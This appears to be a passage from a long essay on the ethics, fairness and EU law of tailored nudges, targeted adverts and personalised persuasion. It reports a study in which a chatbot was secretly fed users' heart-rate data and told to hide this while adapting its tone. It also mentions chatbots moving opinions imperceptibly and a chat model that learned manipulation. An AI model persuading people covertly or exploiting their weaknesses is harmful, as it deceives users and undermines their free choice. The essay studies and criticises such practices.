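Defenders of tailoring say that it does what people already do, but with better data. A teacher, for example, explains fractions differently to a confident pupil and a nervous one, and a good shop assistant notices which customers want to be left alone. In *Nudging Using Autonomous Agents*, Nallur, Renaud and Gudkov (2024) call nudges based on people's biases "very much like advertising" in their effectiveness. They also note that every interface has some order and some colours, so an interface without nudges may not exist. Sunstein thinks that trying to remove all manipulation from ordinary life would be "fussy and stern".

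Influence can also be partly honest and partly manipulative. El-Sayed and colleagues describe a fitness coach who cites the proven benefits of exercise and also shames clients about their bodies. Tailoring could make either the evidence or the shaming more effective.

The usual reply is that a company differs in how much it knows and how many people it reaches. A customer in a shop can watch the assistant's face and knows that he wants a sale, and the assistant does not remember her last 500 purchases. Through an app, the company can study the customer in detail while she learns almost nothing about the company. Yeung adds that a speed hump affects one or two cars at a time, whereas a single change by Facebook can affect millions of people.

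El-Sayed and colleagues give further reasons for concern about chatbots, which can adjust their approach after every reply, can move someone's opinion in steps too small to notice, and hold far too many conversations for people to review.

Unequal knowledge is not wrong in itself. Patients want a doctor who knows more than they do and adapts her advice to their fears. They can accept this because she has a duty to use her knowledge for their benefit. The same inequality is a reason to ask more of an insurer or a betting company, which has no such duty by default and earns money from the customer's decision.

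The gains from tailoring are often small, but across many people they can add up to a lot of harm or good. If a free bet raises the chance of relapse by one percentage point among 100,000 people recovering from a gambling problem, it causes 1,000 relapses. A reminder with an effect of the same size, sent to 100,000 students, would help 1,000 of them.

Personalisation also makes bad conduct harder to see, a disadvantage missing from the defence. Anyone who passes a frightening poster in a shop window can complain about it. But if a company shows a frightening advert only to anxious people, and each sees it alone, nobody outside the company may know that there is a pattern.

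### Telling people about the nudge

If secrecy is part of the problem, disclosure is an obvious remedy. Yeung imagines a cafeteria with a sign at the entrance explaining that the staff have put the healthier food in front because many customers want to eat well but find it difficult. She accepts that the sign might meet the objection that the nudge is manipulative. But she quotes the philosopher Luc Bovens, who wrote that such techniques "work best in the dark", and expects the sign to make the nudge less effective.

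There is some evidence against the excuse that a nudge has to be secret to be useful. Nallur and colleagues cite a study of computer-security decisions by Verena Zimmermann and Karen Renaud, which found that making a nudge visible did not reduce its effect. Carrella and colleagues' political adverts also kept their advantage when a pop-up warned people about the targeting. These results cover only a few kinds of influence.

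They do not show that a disclosed nudge is respectful, because it can keep working whether people agree with it or are unable to resist it. Someone who wants to save might be happy to hear that her employer has set a helpful default. But Klenk describes Zaire, an expert in online marketing who is about to turn 30 and sees more and more adverts for baby products. She knows exactly how the targeting works and tries to ignore it, but she begins to doubt her decision not to have children.

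A designer can try to find out whether people want a nudge by giving them an easy way to turn it off. If most students who get study reminders keep them when they could stop them with one tap, that is fairly good evidence that they want them. Keeping a nudge is weaker evidence when the behaviour it encourages is compulsive, since a gambler may keep receiving free bets that he wishes he could refuse.

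For similar reasons, Sunstein concludes that consent can justify manipulation but transparency cannot. A smoker who asks an app to frighten her out of smoking has agreed to the method, but she has not agreed if the app only tells her that it will do so.

Real consent is hard to get online. Yeung cites an estimate that reading every privacy policy one accepts would take 244 hours a year, and she argues that agreeing to a data policy is not agreeing to be deceived. She imagines Facebook using its news feed to favour certain candidates in an election. A notice that its algorithm serves the company's commercial success would not be enough to authorise this, though a notice that the feed was designed to favour Facebook's preferred candidates would at least let people who read it leave. Susser and colleagues agree that a bare warning is too little, because people also need to know who is influencing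 them, how and why.

#### A chatbot that used people's heart rates

One experiment suggests that it may be hard to disclose an influence in a way people can use. In *Sensed but Not Told*, Wei, Qu and colleagues (2026) had 24 people talk to a chatbot through a virtual-reality headset that could measure their heart rate and pupil size. Each person had four conversations of six to eight minutes, in which the chatbot argued against an opinion they held on a subject such as education or social media.

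In two of the conversations, the researchers gave the chatbot the measurements and told it to infer the person's state, choose a suitable tone and not mention the signals. In the other two, it received neither the measurements nor these instructions. Participants had one conversation of each kind before they learned about the sensing and one of each kind afterwards.

While the sensing was secret, people rated the chatbot's persuasiveness at 3.75 out of 7 with the signals and 2.33 without them, a difference of 1.42 points (95% confidence interval 0.66 to 2.17). After the disclosure, the difference was 0.33 points and could have been due to chance.

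Across all scorable conversations, people moved towards the chatbot's view in 25 of 47 with the signals and 12 of 46 without them. Wei and colleagues found no clear evidence that disclosure reduced this effect. People may therefore have become more critical of the chatbot without becoming harder to influence. One participant knew about the sensing but still could not tell how the chatbot was using it.

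The experiment is small, and because the disclosure always came halfway through, tiredness or familiarity could explain some of the drop in ratings. The experiment also cannot show that the chatbot read anyone's emotions correctly. The chatbot always received the signals together with instructions to adapt, and its style changed. When it had the signals, 68% of its replies contained a question, compared with 92% when it did not. A more assertive style might have been more persuasive regardless of people's heart rates. A future study could test this by giving the chatbot the same instructions with someone else's heart rate.

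The researchers' practical advice is sound even if the effect turns out to be smaller. They recommend showing people when a system is using their signals to shape its replies, because a single notice at the start is easy to forget. They also want users to be able to turn off the adaptation and the instructions that go with it without losing the service.

### Questions for a reviewer

Nallur and colleagues suggest examining a nudge while its designers are planning it, while they are building it and after they release it. They use the example of an electronic wallet that rounds up each purchase, puts the difference into savings, and uses AI to recommend financial products. Someone reviewing such a wallet could ask these questions:

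1. **Who gains if the user follows the advice?** The user's family has an interest in her savings, and the company may earn a commission. The reviewer can ask what the wallet would recommend if every product paid the company the same.
2. **Would users agree that they are better off?** The company should know what they were saving for when they joined, and should ask a sample of them a year later whether the wallet helped, including people who have stopped using it.
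3. **Whose choices did the model learn from?** If most customers never changed an old default, the model may be recommending their inertia back to them.
4. **Which weakness does each nudge rely on, and does it correct that weakness or exploit it?** Rounding up helps people who forget to save. A countdown beside a risky investment takes advantage of people who panic.
5. **What would the message look like if its only purpose were to help the user understand the decision?** This is a way to apply Klenk's test. The reviewer can write that version and ask the company to explain every difference. It also helps to see which messages the company refused to send even though they performed well. If there are none, it has probably been choosing by results alone.
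6. **Would the company be willing to show the user its reason for sending this message now?** "You tend to overspend on payday, so we are reminding you of your savings goal" would probably be welcome. "You tend to take risks late at night, so we are showing you this investment" would not.
7. **Can the user refuse easily, and does the refusal last?** Someone who agreed once, perhaps by leaving a box ticked, needs to be able to find the setting and change her mind without a penalty. A wallet that asks again every morning has not accepted her answer.
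8. **What has the system learned to do since the last review?** An adaptive wallet may be sending messages that no one had seen when the company approved it. The reviewer should read whole sequences of messages to individual users, especially those who respond most strongly.

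## Judging whether tailoring is fair to groups and to vulnerable people

A reviewer could read every message that a savings wallet sends to one customer, find them all honest and helpful, and still miss something unfair. The wallet might show its best account mainly to men, or send its riskiest offers to people who have just lost their jobs. Fairness depends partly on what other people receive, so the reviewer has to compare customers. Critics complain that tailoring benefits some groups more than others, discriminates, stereotypes people and exploits the vulnerable, though there is a serious reply to each complaint.

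### When one group gains more than another

Suppose a college has 1,000 students, half full-time and half part-time, and can send 500 reminders to file the financial aid form. Without a reminder, 60% of full-time students and 40% of part-time students would file, a gap of 20 percentage points. A reminder raises a full-time student's chance of filing by 8 points and a part-time student's by 2.

| Who gets the 500 reminders | Extra filings, full-time | Extra filings, part-time | Total | Gap afterwards |
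|---|---|---|---|---|
| 500 full-time (targeting by effect) | 40 | 0 | 40 | 28 points |
| 250 of each (even split) | 20 | 5 | 25 | 23 points |
| 100 full-time, 400 part-time (equal gains) | 8 | 8 | 16 | 20 points |
| 500 part-time | 0 | 10 | 10 | 18 points |

The argument for efficiency is that targeting by effect helps 15 more students than an even split. Under an even split, those students would go without money for their studies, and it would be hard to tell them that this was done to share the reminders out evenly. A college that cares about part-time students could also help them in another way, such as evening appointments with an adviser. This is a good argument if the college actually offers the appointments.

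The argument for equality is that part-time students have the same claim on the college as anyone else. Equality can mean an equal chance of a reminder, which gives the even split, or an equal gain, which takes four times as many reminders for the part-time students. A well-known weakness of equality, which philosophers call levelling down, is that a college can also treat both groups equally by sending no reminders or by making them useless to everybody.

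Someone who cares more about the worst-off students than about the gap would count a badly off student's filing for more. *Welfare as a Guiding Principle for Machine Learning* (2025), a paper on welfare economics, describes the usual way to do this: give each person's outcome a weight chosen by the planner. If a part-time student's filing counts *w* times as much as a full-time student's, a reminder is worth 0.02*w* for a part-time student and 0.08 for a full-time one. The college should therefore favour part-time students only if *w* is above 4.

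With any fixed weight other than 4, the best rule sends every reminder to one group. So a defender of the even split needs a different reason, such as that further gains matter less once a group has already had some. *Policy Learning with α-Expected Welfare* (2025) instead chooses the rule with the best average outcome among the worst-off share of people, such as the bottom tenth. As that share shrinks, the rule approaches the philosopher John Rawls's difference principle, which judges arrangements by how the least advantaged fare.

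Helping the worst off first can do less good overall, though how much less varies. At CUNY, reminding the students least likely to renew their financial aid did worse than reminding students at random. In a study of unemployed people that Liu and colleagues discuss, the predicted length of a person's unemployment was generally unrelated to how much they benefited from help, so helping the likely long-term unemployed first should do about as well as choosing at random. A low chance of filing for aid is also an imperfect sign of hardship, since a student from a rich family may not file because she would get nothing.

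Before choosing between these principles, the college should ask why the reminder helps part-time students so little. The 2 points measure the effect of this particular reminder. If it arrives during working hours and directs students to a help desk that closes at five, a different message might gain 6 points and make the choice much easier.

### Building the choice into the rule

Viviano and Bradic (2020), in *Fair Policy Targeting*, propose a method for building a fairness principle into a targeting rule. They measure what a rule π does for group *s* by its average gain:

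*W*ₛ(π) = E[(*Y*(1) − *Y*(0)) π(*X*, *S*) | *S* = *s*]

Here π(*X*, *S*) is the chance that the rule treats a person with characteristics *X* who belongs to group *S*. The method then has two steps:

1. Keep only the rules under which neither group could gain more without the other gaining less. These rules form the Pareto frontier. A computer finds them by maximising α*W*₁(π) + (1 − α)*W*₀(π) for many values of α between 0 and 1.
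2. From those rules, choose the least unfair one, according to a measure of unfairness that the organisation has picked.

The first step prevents levelling down. In the college example, it rules out sending no reminders, because both groups could do better, but keeps every way of dividing all 500 between them. If the college measures unfairness by the difference in gains and sends *n* reminders to part-time students, the second step is to find where the gains are equal. This happens when 0.02*n* = 0.08(500 − *n*), which gives *n* = 400.

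The organisation has to defend its measure of unfairness, but not a particular weight for each group. If the college measured the difference between the groups' chances of getting a reminder, the method would choose the even split. If it objected to part-time students gaining less but not to their gaining more, the method would send all 500 reminders to part-time students.

Viviano and Bradic tried the method on data from an entrepreneurship programme for students. There were 335 finalists, 26% of them women, and a rule could admit at most 150. The outcome was whether a student worked in the start-up after the programme ended. These are the estimated rates under three of the rules they compared:

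| Rule | Women | Men |
|---|---|---|
| Highest total, may use gender | 37.6% | 27.2% |
| Highest total, may not use gender, women must gain at least as much as men | 33.1% | 26.5% |
| Fair policy targeting, with the most equal chances of a place | 43.3% | 20.8% |

The second rule left both women and men worse off than the first did, although its restrictions look like protection for women. The third rule is harder to judge because it made the chances of a place more equal but doubled the gap in outcomes, which already favoured women. These estimates are rough because there were so few students, but they show how much judgements of fairness depend on the chosen measure. *Fair Policy Learning under Bipartite Network Interference* (2026) extends the approach to pollution controls, where treating one power plant affects the health of many communities.

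### A trial that tried to narrow a gap

Tailoring can also help people who have been missing out. Pupils in New York City apply to high school by ranking programmes from a list of more than 900, and a central algorithm matches each pupil to one. Earlier research found that Black, Hispanic and low-income pupils were especially likely to end up in a weaker programme than they could have got into, even when compared only with programmes no further from home.

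In *Personalized Recommendations Without Inducing Congestion*, Chiang, Peng and colleagues (2026) worked with the city to email families at middle schools that had sent fewer than 15% of their pupils to high-performing high schools. Each family received a personal list of high-performing programmes within 45 minutes of the pupil's home, where the city's model gave the pupil at least a 99% chance of a place. The researchers did not tailor the lists to race or personality.

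If the emails led too many pupils to apply to the same programme, some who had a 99% chance of getting in would lose that chance. The researchers simulated this using the previous year's applications, assuming that one pupil in five would follow a recommendation. When they recommended every suitable programme to every eligible pupil, the pupils with the fewest options lost most. Those with only one suitable programme nearby got into the recommended programme 52% of the time, compared with 91% for those with five or more.

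The team therefore limited how many pupils could receive each recommendation, and spread the recommendations out by counting a pupil's second for less than the first. One way to do this is to value *k* recommendations at √*k*, so the first is worth 1 and the second adds only 0.41. In the simulation, the success rate for pupils with one option rose to 76%. The balanced rule reached 9,804 pupils and produced 1,744 matches to recommended programmes, compared with 7,838 pupils and 1,520 matches under a rule that sent the same number of recommendations but only tried to send as many as the limits allowed. Spreading recommendations out was both fairer and more efficient here because a pupil can take only one place, so a fifth recommendation does little for someone who already has four.

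In the randomised trial, 16.4% of the 444 pupils whose families got the emails applied to a recommended programme. Among the 822 control pupils, 10.5% applied to a programme that the emails would have recommended (*p* = 0.011). The share matched to such a programme was 5.6% with the emails and 3.3% without, a difference that is only suggestive (*p* = 0.071). No recommended programme turned down a pupil from the email group.

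The control group got the city's usual messages, so the trial measured the effect of the emails, not the advantage of a personal list over a generic one. In simulation, giving everyone at a school the same list caused even more crowding. None of the trial's 15 programmes was in the Bronx or Staten Island, so it left out some of the places with the greatest need.

Places are limited, so a pupil who gains one may take it from another. The researchers protected applicants with a high chance of admission but accepted that others might lose out. They estimate that recommendations could safely produce at most about 870 matches among nearly 5,000 eligible pupils with the same 15 programmes. Helping many more would require more good schools. A match also doesn't always benefit the pupil. In a survey, the most common reason families gave for ignoring a recommendation was that the programme did not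 suit the child's interests.

### Discrimination that nobody asked for

An employer might pay to show a job advert to all adults in a city and find that mostly men saw it. The same divergent delivery complicated the personality experiments on Facebook, but here the concern is who doesn't get to see the job.

In 2019, Ali, Sapiezynski and colleagues developed a way to show that the platform was responsible for differences in who saw adverts. They ran pairs of adverts on Facebook with the same targeting and compared their audiences. The audience for bodybuilding adverts was more than 80% male. Other studies found similar patterns in adverts with more at stake. *Applied and Filtered* (2026) cites work by Anja Lambrecht and Catherine Tucker, who found that women saw fewer adverts for science and technology careers than men did, even though the advertiser had not targeted either sex.

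Corpus and Koenecke (2026), in *Into the Unknown*, list three main causes:

- The platform predicts who will find an advert relevant, and its predictions may follow stereotypes.
- Some groups cost more to reach because more advertisers compete for them.
- Groups differ in how often they click.

The second cause can skew a job ad's audience without any prediction about the job. Suppose shops compete for women's attention, so that 1,000 views by women cost $6 and 1,000 views by men cost $4. An employer who spends $120 on each group gets 20,000 views by women and 30,000 by men. If the platform just buys the cheapest views, they all go to men.

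Corpus and Koenecke studied Google Search adverts for a US state agency that helps people start businesses. The agency wanted to reach men and women equally and did not target by gender. Over 31 weeks, the campaign designed to get the most clicks showed 55% of its adverts to men, counting only people whose gender Google had inferred. An otherwise identical campaign, designed to get people to use the website's resources after clicking, had no consistent gender skew. Men clicked more often in the first campaign, which may explain the difference, so an agency that chooses clicks as its goal may unintentionally affect who sees its adverts.

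#### What the corrections achieve

Meta, which owns Facebook, agreed in 2022 to correct skewed delivery of housing adverts in a settlement with the US Justice Department. Its system compares the people who see an advert with those who could have seen it. The difference, which Meta calls variance, is

½ Σ | share of possible views − share of actual views |

with the sum taken over the groups. If men and women should each get half of the views but get 40% and 60%, the variance is ½(0.1 + 0.1) = 10%. The system then raises or lowers the advertiser's bids to bring the shares closer together.

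Imana, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *External Evaluation of Discrimination Mitigation Efforts in Meta's Ad Delivery*, tested Meta's correction by running the same adverts with and without it. In all 18 comparisons by race, the variance was above 10% without the correction and below 10% with it, so the correction meets the settlement's requirement. But adverts reached 9.8% fewer people on average, and reaching each person cost 12% more. In four of six comparisons using an advert for a hair product, both groups saw less of the advert, which is an example of levelling down.

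The settlement also counts views instead of people. An advert that 100 men each see once and one woman sees 100 times would count as equal. Meta has to meet the 10% limit on race for only 81% of the larger adverts. If spending on housing adverts resembles spending on political ones, Meta could meet that target even if the biggest campaigns, which would account for 79% of all views, exceeded the limit.

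Meta has voluntarily extended the system to adverts for jobs and credit, where it seems to have less effect. When Imana and colleagues labelled the hair advert as housing, about 43% of its views went to Black users. With a job or credit label, the share was 55% to 60%, not far below the 60% to 65% with no correction. This result comes from a single advert, but it is a reason to test a voluntary correction before relying on it.

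An advertiser can also split its budget between separate campaigns for men and women. Imana and colleagues found that this reached more people at a lower cost than Meta's correction. When the state agency tried it, men's share of views in the click campaign fell from 55% to 52%. Men still got more views for the same spending because women cost more to reach. These campaigns also excluded everyone whose gender Google had not inferred, a group that may include more poor and non-binary people. When the agency included them, men's share was 54.7%, close to the original 55%.

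#### Who is responsible

The best defence of skewed delivery is that it reflects what people want. Few people would object if mostly Black women saw an advert for a hair product made for them. If two groups differ in how often they respond, forcing equal delivery wastes money and shows people adverts they do not care about, even when the platform's predictions are perfect.

This defence is weaker for jobs, housing, credit and public services. A woman cannot show interest in a job she never hears about, and women's past clicks partly reflect the jobs that were open to them. *Discrimination, artificial intelligence, and algorithmic decision-making* (2025) points out that women may not realise that a campaign has left them out, so they are also unlikely to complain. Someone who misses a job may lose a career, which is a more serious loss than the money a shop loses by showing an advert more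 evenly and less efficiently.

Two European equality bodies have found that a platform can be at fault for discrimination even if nobody instructed it to discriminate. *Facebook enables gender discrimination in job ads, European human rights body rules* (Dotto, 2025) reports that the Netherlands Institute for Human Rights found that Facebook showed adverts for "typically female professions" mainly to women. The complainants' law firm, Prakken d'Oliveira, reports that the institute said Meta had a duty to monitor its algorithm for stereotyping and to counteract it. *Meta rejects French rights watchdog's ruling against algorithm* (Reuters, 2025) describes a similar French decision, which Meta disputes. Holding Meta responsible seems morally right, because only Meta can see where all the adverts go.

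### Why deleting the trait may not help

An organisation that deletes sex and race from its data to avoid discrimination may still treat groups differently, because other facts can act as proxies, meaning that they carry much of the same information. Suppose 70% of a college's women and 30% of its men study part-time. If the college sends reminders only to full-time students, it reaches 30% of the women and 70% of the men, even though it didn't use data on sex.

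With enough data, a model can combine many weak proxies into a strong one. Meta's system for reducing skew in advert delivery adjusts bids without receiving any user's race or gender. It can still shift delivery between groups using the advert's current variance and a list of numbers summarising the user's data. A system can therefore also create a skew without receiving anyone's race.

Deleting the trait also makes a skew harder to find. Without Google's guesses about people's gender, the state agency would not have discovered that its adverts favoured men. Meta estimates race from surnames and postcodes to measure its own results. Checking for discrimination therefore conflicts with privacy, because it means collecting or guessing facts that people may want to keep private. A partial answer is to keep the trait for checking but leave it out of the targeting rule.

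Sometimes, however, a rule can treat people well only if it uses the trait. For example, a reminder might raise filings by 8 points among half of the students and lower them by 4 points among the rest, perhaps because its wording offends them. If the college may not use the trait that separates the two groups, sending the reminder to everyone gives the highest average filing rate, a gain of 2 points, but harms half of the students.

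*Leave No One Undermined* (2025) offers a compromise for such cases. It calculates regret, the shortfall from the best possible outcome, separately for each group and raises it to a power before averaging, so that large losses to one group count for more. If the college treats a random share *δ* of students and squares the regrets, it has to minimise

½[8(1 − *δ*)]² + ½(4*δ*)²

The answer is *δ* = 0.8. The average gain falls from 2 points to 1.6, and the second group's loss falls from 4 points to 3.2. This is a small improvement, and using the trait would work far better. It might be better to rewrite the reminder so that it offends no one.

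### Treating a person as a group average

Suppose women on a careers website click on part-time jobs more often than men do, and the website starts showing part-time jobs first to every woman. Even if the average is accurate, a woman who wants a full-time job now has to search harder than a man who wants one, because the website used the average for women instead of asking what she wants.

The natural reply is that every prediction relies on averages. A doctor estimates a patient's risk from data on other patients, and a model that uses only a customer's own purchases still has to learn from other customers what those purchases predict. A generic message has the same problem, because it treats everyone as the average person.

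The objection to using group averages therefore depends on the case, and is strongest when the person loses something important, cannot correct the mistake, and belongs to a group that has often suffered from the same assumption. The careers website could also strengthen the pattern it relies on. If women see mainly part-time jobs, they will click on more of them, and next year's data will seem to confirm the stereotype.

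#### Is personality different from race, sex or age?

Tailoring to personality is arguably less objectionable. Introverts have not faced laws that barred them from voting or owning property, and a message written for introverts doesn't usually suggest that they are inferior. When an employer, a landlord and a bank all make the same assumption about a person because of her race, the harms add up. An introvert who sees an advert written for introverts doesn't suffer that combined harm.

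Age is an intermediate case. Most people pass through every stage of life, so a rule that favours the young can treat people equally over their lifetimes if it stays in place that long. But that does little to help a 55-year-old who needs a job now.

People do not choose to be anxious, and few can stop at will, so whether people choose a trait does not clearly separate personality from traits such as age. A neuroticism score may also reveal more about someone's private life than their age does.

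Inferring personality scores also involves stereotyping. A model that classifies someone as introverted because she likes *Stargate* relies on data about other people who like it, and such inferences are often wrong.

Personality can also be a proxy for sex. Women tend to score somewhat higher than men on questionnaires about neuroticism. Suppose the difference is 0.4 standard deviations, scores follow bell curves, and a company has equal numbers of male and female customers. If it sends frightening adverts to the fifth of customers with the highest scores, about 64% of the recipients will be women. The company cannot dismiss this imbalance by saying that it targeted personality.

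A reviewer therefore has good reason to be stricter about tailoring to race and sex than to personality, but no reason to approve tailoring to personality without scrutiny. The measured benefit also matters. The tiny gain from using personal information in Hackenburg and colleagues' political study is a weak justification for varying the argument by people's age or gender.

#### Groups that only an algorithm recognises

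An algorithm can also sort people into groups that have no name. It might find that customers who type slowly, shop after midnight and own an old phone accept higher prices. These people do not think of themselves as a group, and the pattern may be unrelated to race or sex.

Wachter (2022), in *The Theory of Artificial Immutability*, argues that anti-discrimination law should protect such groups. The law has traditionally been concerned with characteristics that people cannot change, and she says that an algorithmic group can be unchangeable in practice. She gives five reasons, which the midnight shoppers can illustrate:

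- Opacity: they do not know that the company uses typing speed.
- Vagueness: even if they knew, they could not tell how slow is too slow.
- Instability: the company may retrain the model next week and use something else.
- Involuntariness and invisibility: the company collects the data without their choosing or noticing it.
- Lack of a social concept: there is no word for the group, so its members cannot easily find each other or protest together.

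Someone who knows that a shop charges more on Saturdays can come on a Tuesday, but the midnight shopper has no such option. This difference is a strong reason to think that a trivial characteristic can matter as much as a familiar one.

It is hard to decide which kinds of sorting to restrict. Every recommender sorts people into nameless groups, usually to decide something as harmless as the next song, and a rule against all such sorting would end personalisation. Nameless groups also lack the history that makes racial discrimination so damaging. It would be more practical to ask for explanations and a right to object for important decisions, such as those about a price, a loan or a job.

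### Who counts as vulnerable

The remaining complaint is that companies can use tailoring to find and exploit people's weaknesses. Nearly everyone agrees that a company should not do this to a child or a person with dementia. On the traditional view, vulnerability is a property of certain people. This allows clear rules, since a company can check a customer's age and leave children out of a campaign.

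The legal scholar Ryan Calo questioned this view in *Digital Market Manipulation* (2014), arguing that companies can now discover when and how each consumer is easiest to influence. In one of his examples, a man who is trying not to snack gets a text from a nearby doughnut shop when he is least able to resist. He may be a competent adult who would ignore the same text an hour later. On Calo's account, anyone can be vulnerable at times, and a company can wait for those times to contact them.

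Helberger, Sax and colleagues went further in *Choice Architectures in the Digital Economy* (2022). They were responding to European consumer law, which distinguishes the average consumer, who is reasonably well informed and careful, from vulnerable groups such as children. They argue that everyone is vulnerable in digital markets because of the relationship between customer and company. The company designs the setting, records what people do in it, and can keep experimenting until it finds what works. Customers are vulnerable even before the company exploits this power, much as a tenant is vulnerable to a landlord who has kept a key.

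One objection to calling everyone vulnerable is that the word then no longer identifies who needs protection most. A gambling addict who loses his rent needs more protection than a tired office worker who buys a doughnut. But we can accept that anyone can be vulnerable and still give some groups extra protection. Some people need protection all the time, and a list of protected groups can cover them. Others need it at particular times, such as after a bereavement, late at night, or while an app is being tuned to keep them awake, and rules about design can protect them.

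Defenders of tailoring point out that the same knowledge can protect people. A bank that notices signs of compulsive gambling can offer to block payments to betting sites, and a shop can stop sending offers to a customer whose spending has suddenly doubled. A ban on inferring that someone is struggling would prevent this kind of help. That is a good reason to allow some inferences, as long as the company uses them to hold back marketing or offer help, and keeps them from the people who design its sales campaigns.

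Causal targeting needs particular care because it selects the people whose behaviour an intervention changes most. For a reminder about student aid, these may be forgetful people. For an expensive loan, they may be people who are desperate, and for a free bet, people who are addicted to gambling. Targeting can single out vulnerable people in this way without anyone intending it, as with Williams and colleagues' chat model.

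A reviewer can look for this by checking how the effect is distributed. Suppose a betting offer leads 95 of every 100 customers to spend £1 more a month and the other five to spend £100 more. The average increase is only £5.95, but 84% of the extra money comes from five people. The company can check for this by grouping its customers by predicted effect, as Athey and colleagues grouped students. It should then contact some people in the top group and find out how they are getting on before it sends them another offer.

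## Checking the law, consent, disclosure and audits

A betting company that sends another offer to the customers who lose the most may be breaking the law as well as treating them badly. Several laws can apply to one message, because different laws cover the software, the personal data and the sale. The European Union (EU) has some of the most detailed rules.

### Two bans in the EU's AI Act

The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, bans a few uses of artificial intelligence outright. Two of these bans, in force since 2 February 2025, are directly relevant to tailored interventions. Article 5(1)(a) covers manipulation, and Article 5(1)(b) covers the exploitation of vulnerability. The European Commission's *Commission Guidelines on prohibited artificial intelligence practices* (2025) explain how the Commission interprets these bans. The guidelines are not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice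 can settle what the Act means.

A company breaks one of these bans only if its conduct meets all four conditions:

| Condition | Manipulation, Article 5(1)(a) | Vulnerability, Article 5(1)(b) |
|---|---|---|
| Action | Selling, supplying or using an AI system | The same |
| Method | Subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques | Exploiting a vulnerability due to age, disability or a specific social or economic situation |
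| Effect | The system aims to distort behaviour materially, or does so, by appreciably impairing people's ability to make an informed decision, and they decide something they otherwise would not have | The system aims to distort behaviour materially, or does so |
| Harm | Significant harm, or a reasonable likelihood of it | The same |

There must also be a plausible causal link from the method to the behaviour and from the behaviour to the harm.

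The Act does not define "purposefully manipulative". The Commission takes it to mean techniques that aim to influence people in a way that undermines their free choice, often by exploiting biases or psychological weaknesses. One of its examples is an AI system that tailors very persuasive messages to someone's personal data. The ban also covers influence that people notice but cannot resist, and it applies even if nobody intended the manipulation. If a system learned to manipulate during training, as Williams and colleagues' chat model did, the company would still be responsible unless the manipulation was incidental and the company had taken suitable precautions.

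Regulators normally judge the effect on behaviour by asking how an average member of the targeted group would react. When the manipulation is highly personalised, they can look at its effect on a particular person instead.

Significant harm can be physical, psychological or financial. The Commission considers how severe and lasting it is, whether it accumulates, how many people it affects and how vulnerable they are. The effect on each individual must also be significant, so the bans probably do not apply to an app that leads a million people to waste €5 each. Fines can reach €35 million or 7% of a company's worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. The Commission wants regulators to interpret the bans narrowly, partly because the fines are so large.

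Only the listed vulnerabilities count. Heavy debt or temporary unemployment can count as a specific economic situation, but loneliness cannot, since anyone may experience it. A company that exploits loneliness could still break the ban on manipulation. Targeting adverts for predatory loans at people in poor postcodes can count as exploiting their economic situation, but targeting people by their model of phone normally does not, even though it hints at their income.

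According to *Recital 29*, part of the Act's preamble, common commercial practices such as advertising are not in themselves harmful manipulation if they comply with the law. For example, the Commission classes a system that detects customers' emotions as persuasion if it does so with their knowledge to give them better support, but as manipulation if it does so secretly to offer them higher prices when they are likely to buy.

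### Profiling, sensitive data and adverts

The EU's main privacy law, the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), treats trait inference as profiling, which means the automated use of personal data to evaluate or predict things about a person. A company needs a legal basis for profiling, such as the person's consent, and must tell the people it profiles. Anyone can object to profiling for direct marketing, and the company must then stop.

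The GDPR is strictest about "special categories" of data, which include race, religion, political opinions, health and sexual orientation. Big Five scores are not on the list, but in 2022 the EU's Court of Justice ruled that data can belong to a special category if it reveals such information indirectly. A neuroticism score could therefore count as health data if a company uses it to find people with depression.

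The GDPR also restricts fully automated decisions that have legal or similarly significant effects on a person. The European Data Protection Board (EDPB, 2025), which brings together the EU's national privacy regulators, has not ruled out that showing someone particular content could be such a decision, especially when the consequences can be serious. An automated loan refusal would probably qualify, but most shoe adverts would not.

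Under the Digital Services Act (DSA), online platforms such as social networks and marketplaces may not show people adverts based on profiling with special-category data. The law firm Pinsent Masons, in *‘Rigid’ guidelines impact online platform advertising*, stresses that this holds even if the person has explicitly consented. Platforms also may not use profiling to target adverts at minors. Another law firm, Lewis Silkin (2025), advises platforms to switch off targeting for everyone under 18.

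Platforms also have to explain their adverts. According to an article on Mondaq, the GDPR requires an explanation when a company collects the data, whereas the DSA requires one in real time, in the advert itself. The DSA explanation must give the main reasons the person is seeing the advert and, according to Mason Hayes & Curran, how to change them where possible.

The EU has had a separate regulation for political adverts since October 2025. Advertisers may target people online only with data collected from those people, and only with their explicit consent. They may not profile voters using special-category data or target anyone who is at least a year below voting age. Cambridge Analytica's method would break these rules, because most of the people it profiled had answered no questions and given no consent. Google and Meta responded to the regulation by no longer running political adverts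 in the EU. Meta also stopped running adverts on social issues, so charities and campaigners lost a way to reach people even if they had never tailored a message.

The GDPR may soon change. In October 2026, the EU's national governments agreed on their position on a set of amendments. White reports in *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus* that the governments want to keep the existing definition of personal data. Negotiations on the final text come next.

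### The proposed Digital Fairness Act

EU consumer law already bans misleading and aggressive sales practices, and its threshold is lower than the AI Act's. A regulator has to show only that a practice is likely to change an average consumer's decision, not that it causes significant harm. If a company targets an especially vulnerable group, the regulator can judge the practice from that group's point of view.

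On 11 November 2026 the Commission proposed replacing the main directive in this area with a Digital Fairness Act. It is not yet law, and neither the European Parliament nor the national governments have taken a position on it. The EU Internet Law & Policy Blog's *The Digital Fairness Act* (2026) describes its main provisions on tailoring and design:

- Article 10 would ban interfaces that are likely to deceive or manipulate consumers. The DSA has a similar ban, but only for platforms, while this one would cover every trader.
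- Article 12 would extend the DSA's limits on profiling minors and using special-category data for adverts to traders that are not platforms.
- Article 13 would ban personalised prices that are likely to cause harm, if the trader knows with reasonable certainty that the customer is a minor or vulnerable.

The Commission could fine companies up to 6% of their worldwide turnover for some large cross-border violations.

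Critics disagree about how far the proposal should go. The proposal would count a consumer as vulnerable because of disability, age, credulity, or a misfortune or circumstance grave enough to impair judgement. Domínguez de Olazábal (2026), in *The EU Promises Digital Fairness*, objects, much as Calo did to the traditional view, that vulnerability depends on the situation and can come from exhaustion or loneliness alone. By contrast, the think tank CIPL argued in *The DFA Vulnerability Paradox* (2026), before the text appeared, that new rules on vulnerability would be redundant and would do real harm to privacy.

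It is reasonable to worry about privacy if a law requires companies to find out who is vulnerable. The draft avoids this problem by stating that traders need not process extra data to do so. But privacy is a poor argument against banning adverts that exploit a known weakness, because a company that targets the weakness has already inferred it. The Commission's impact assessment favoured such a general ban, but Article 12 does not include one.

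### An app that looks for impulsive shoppers

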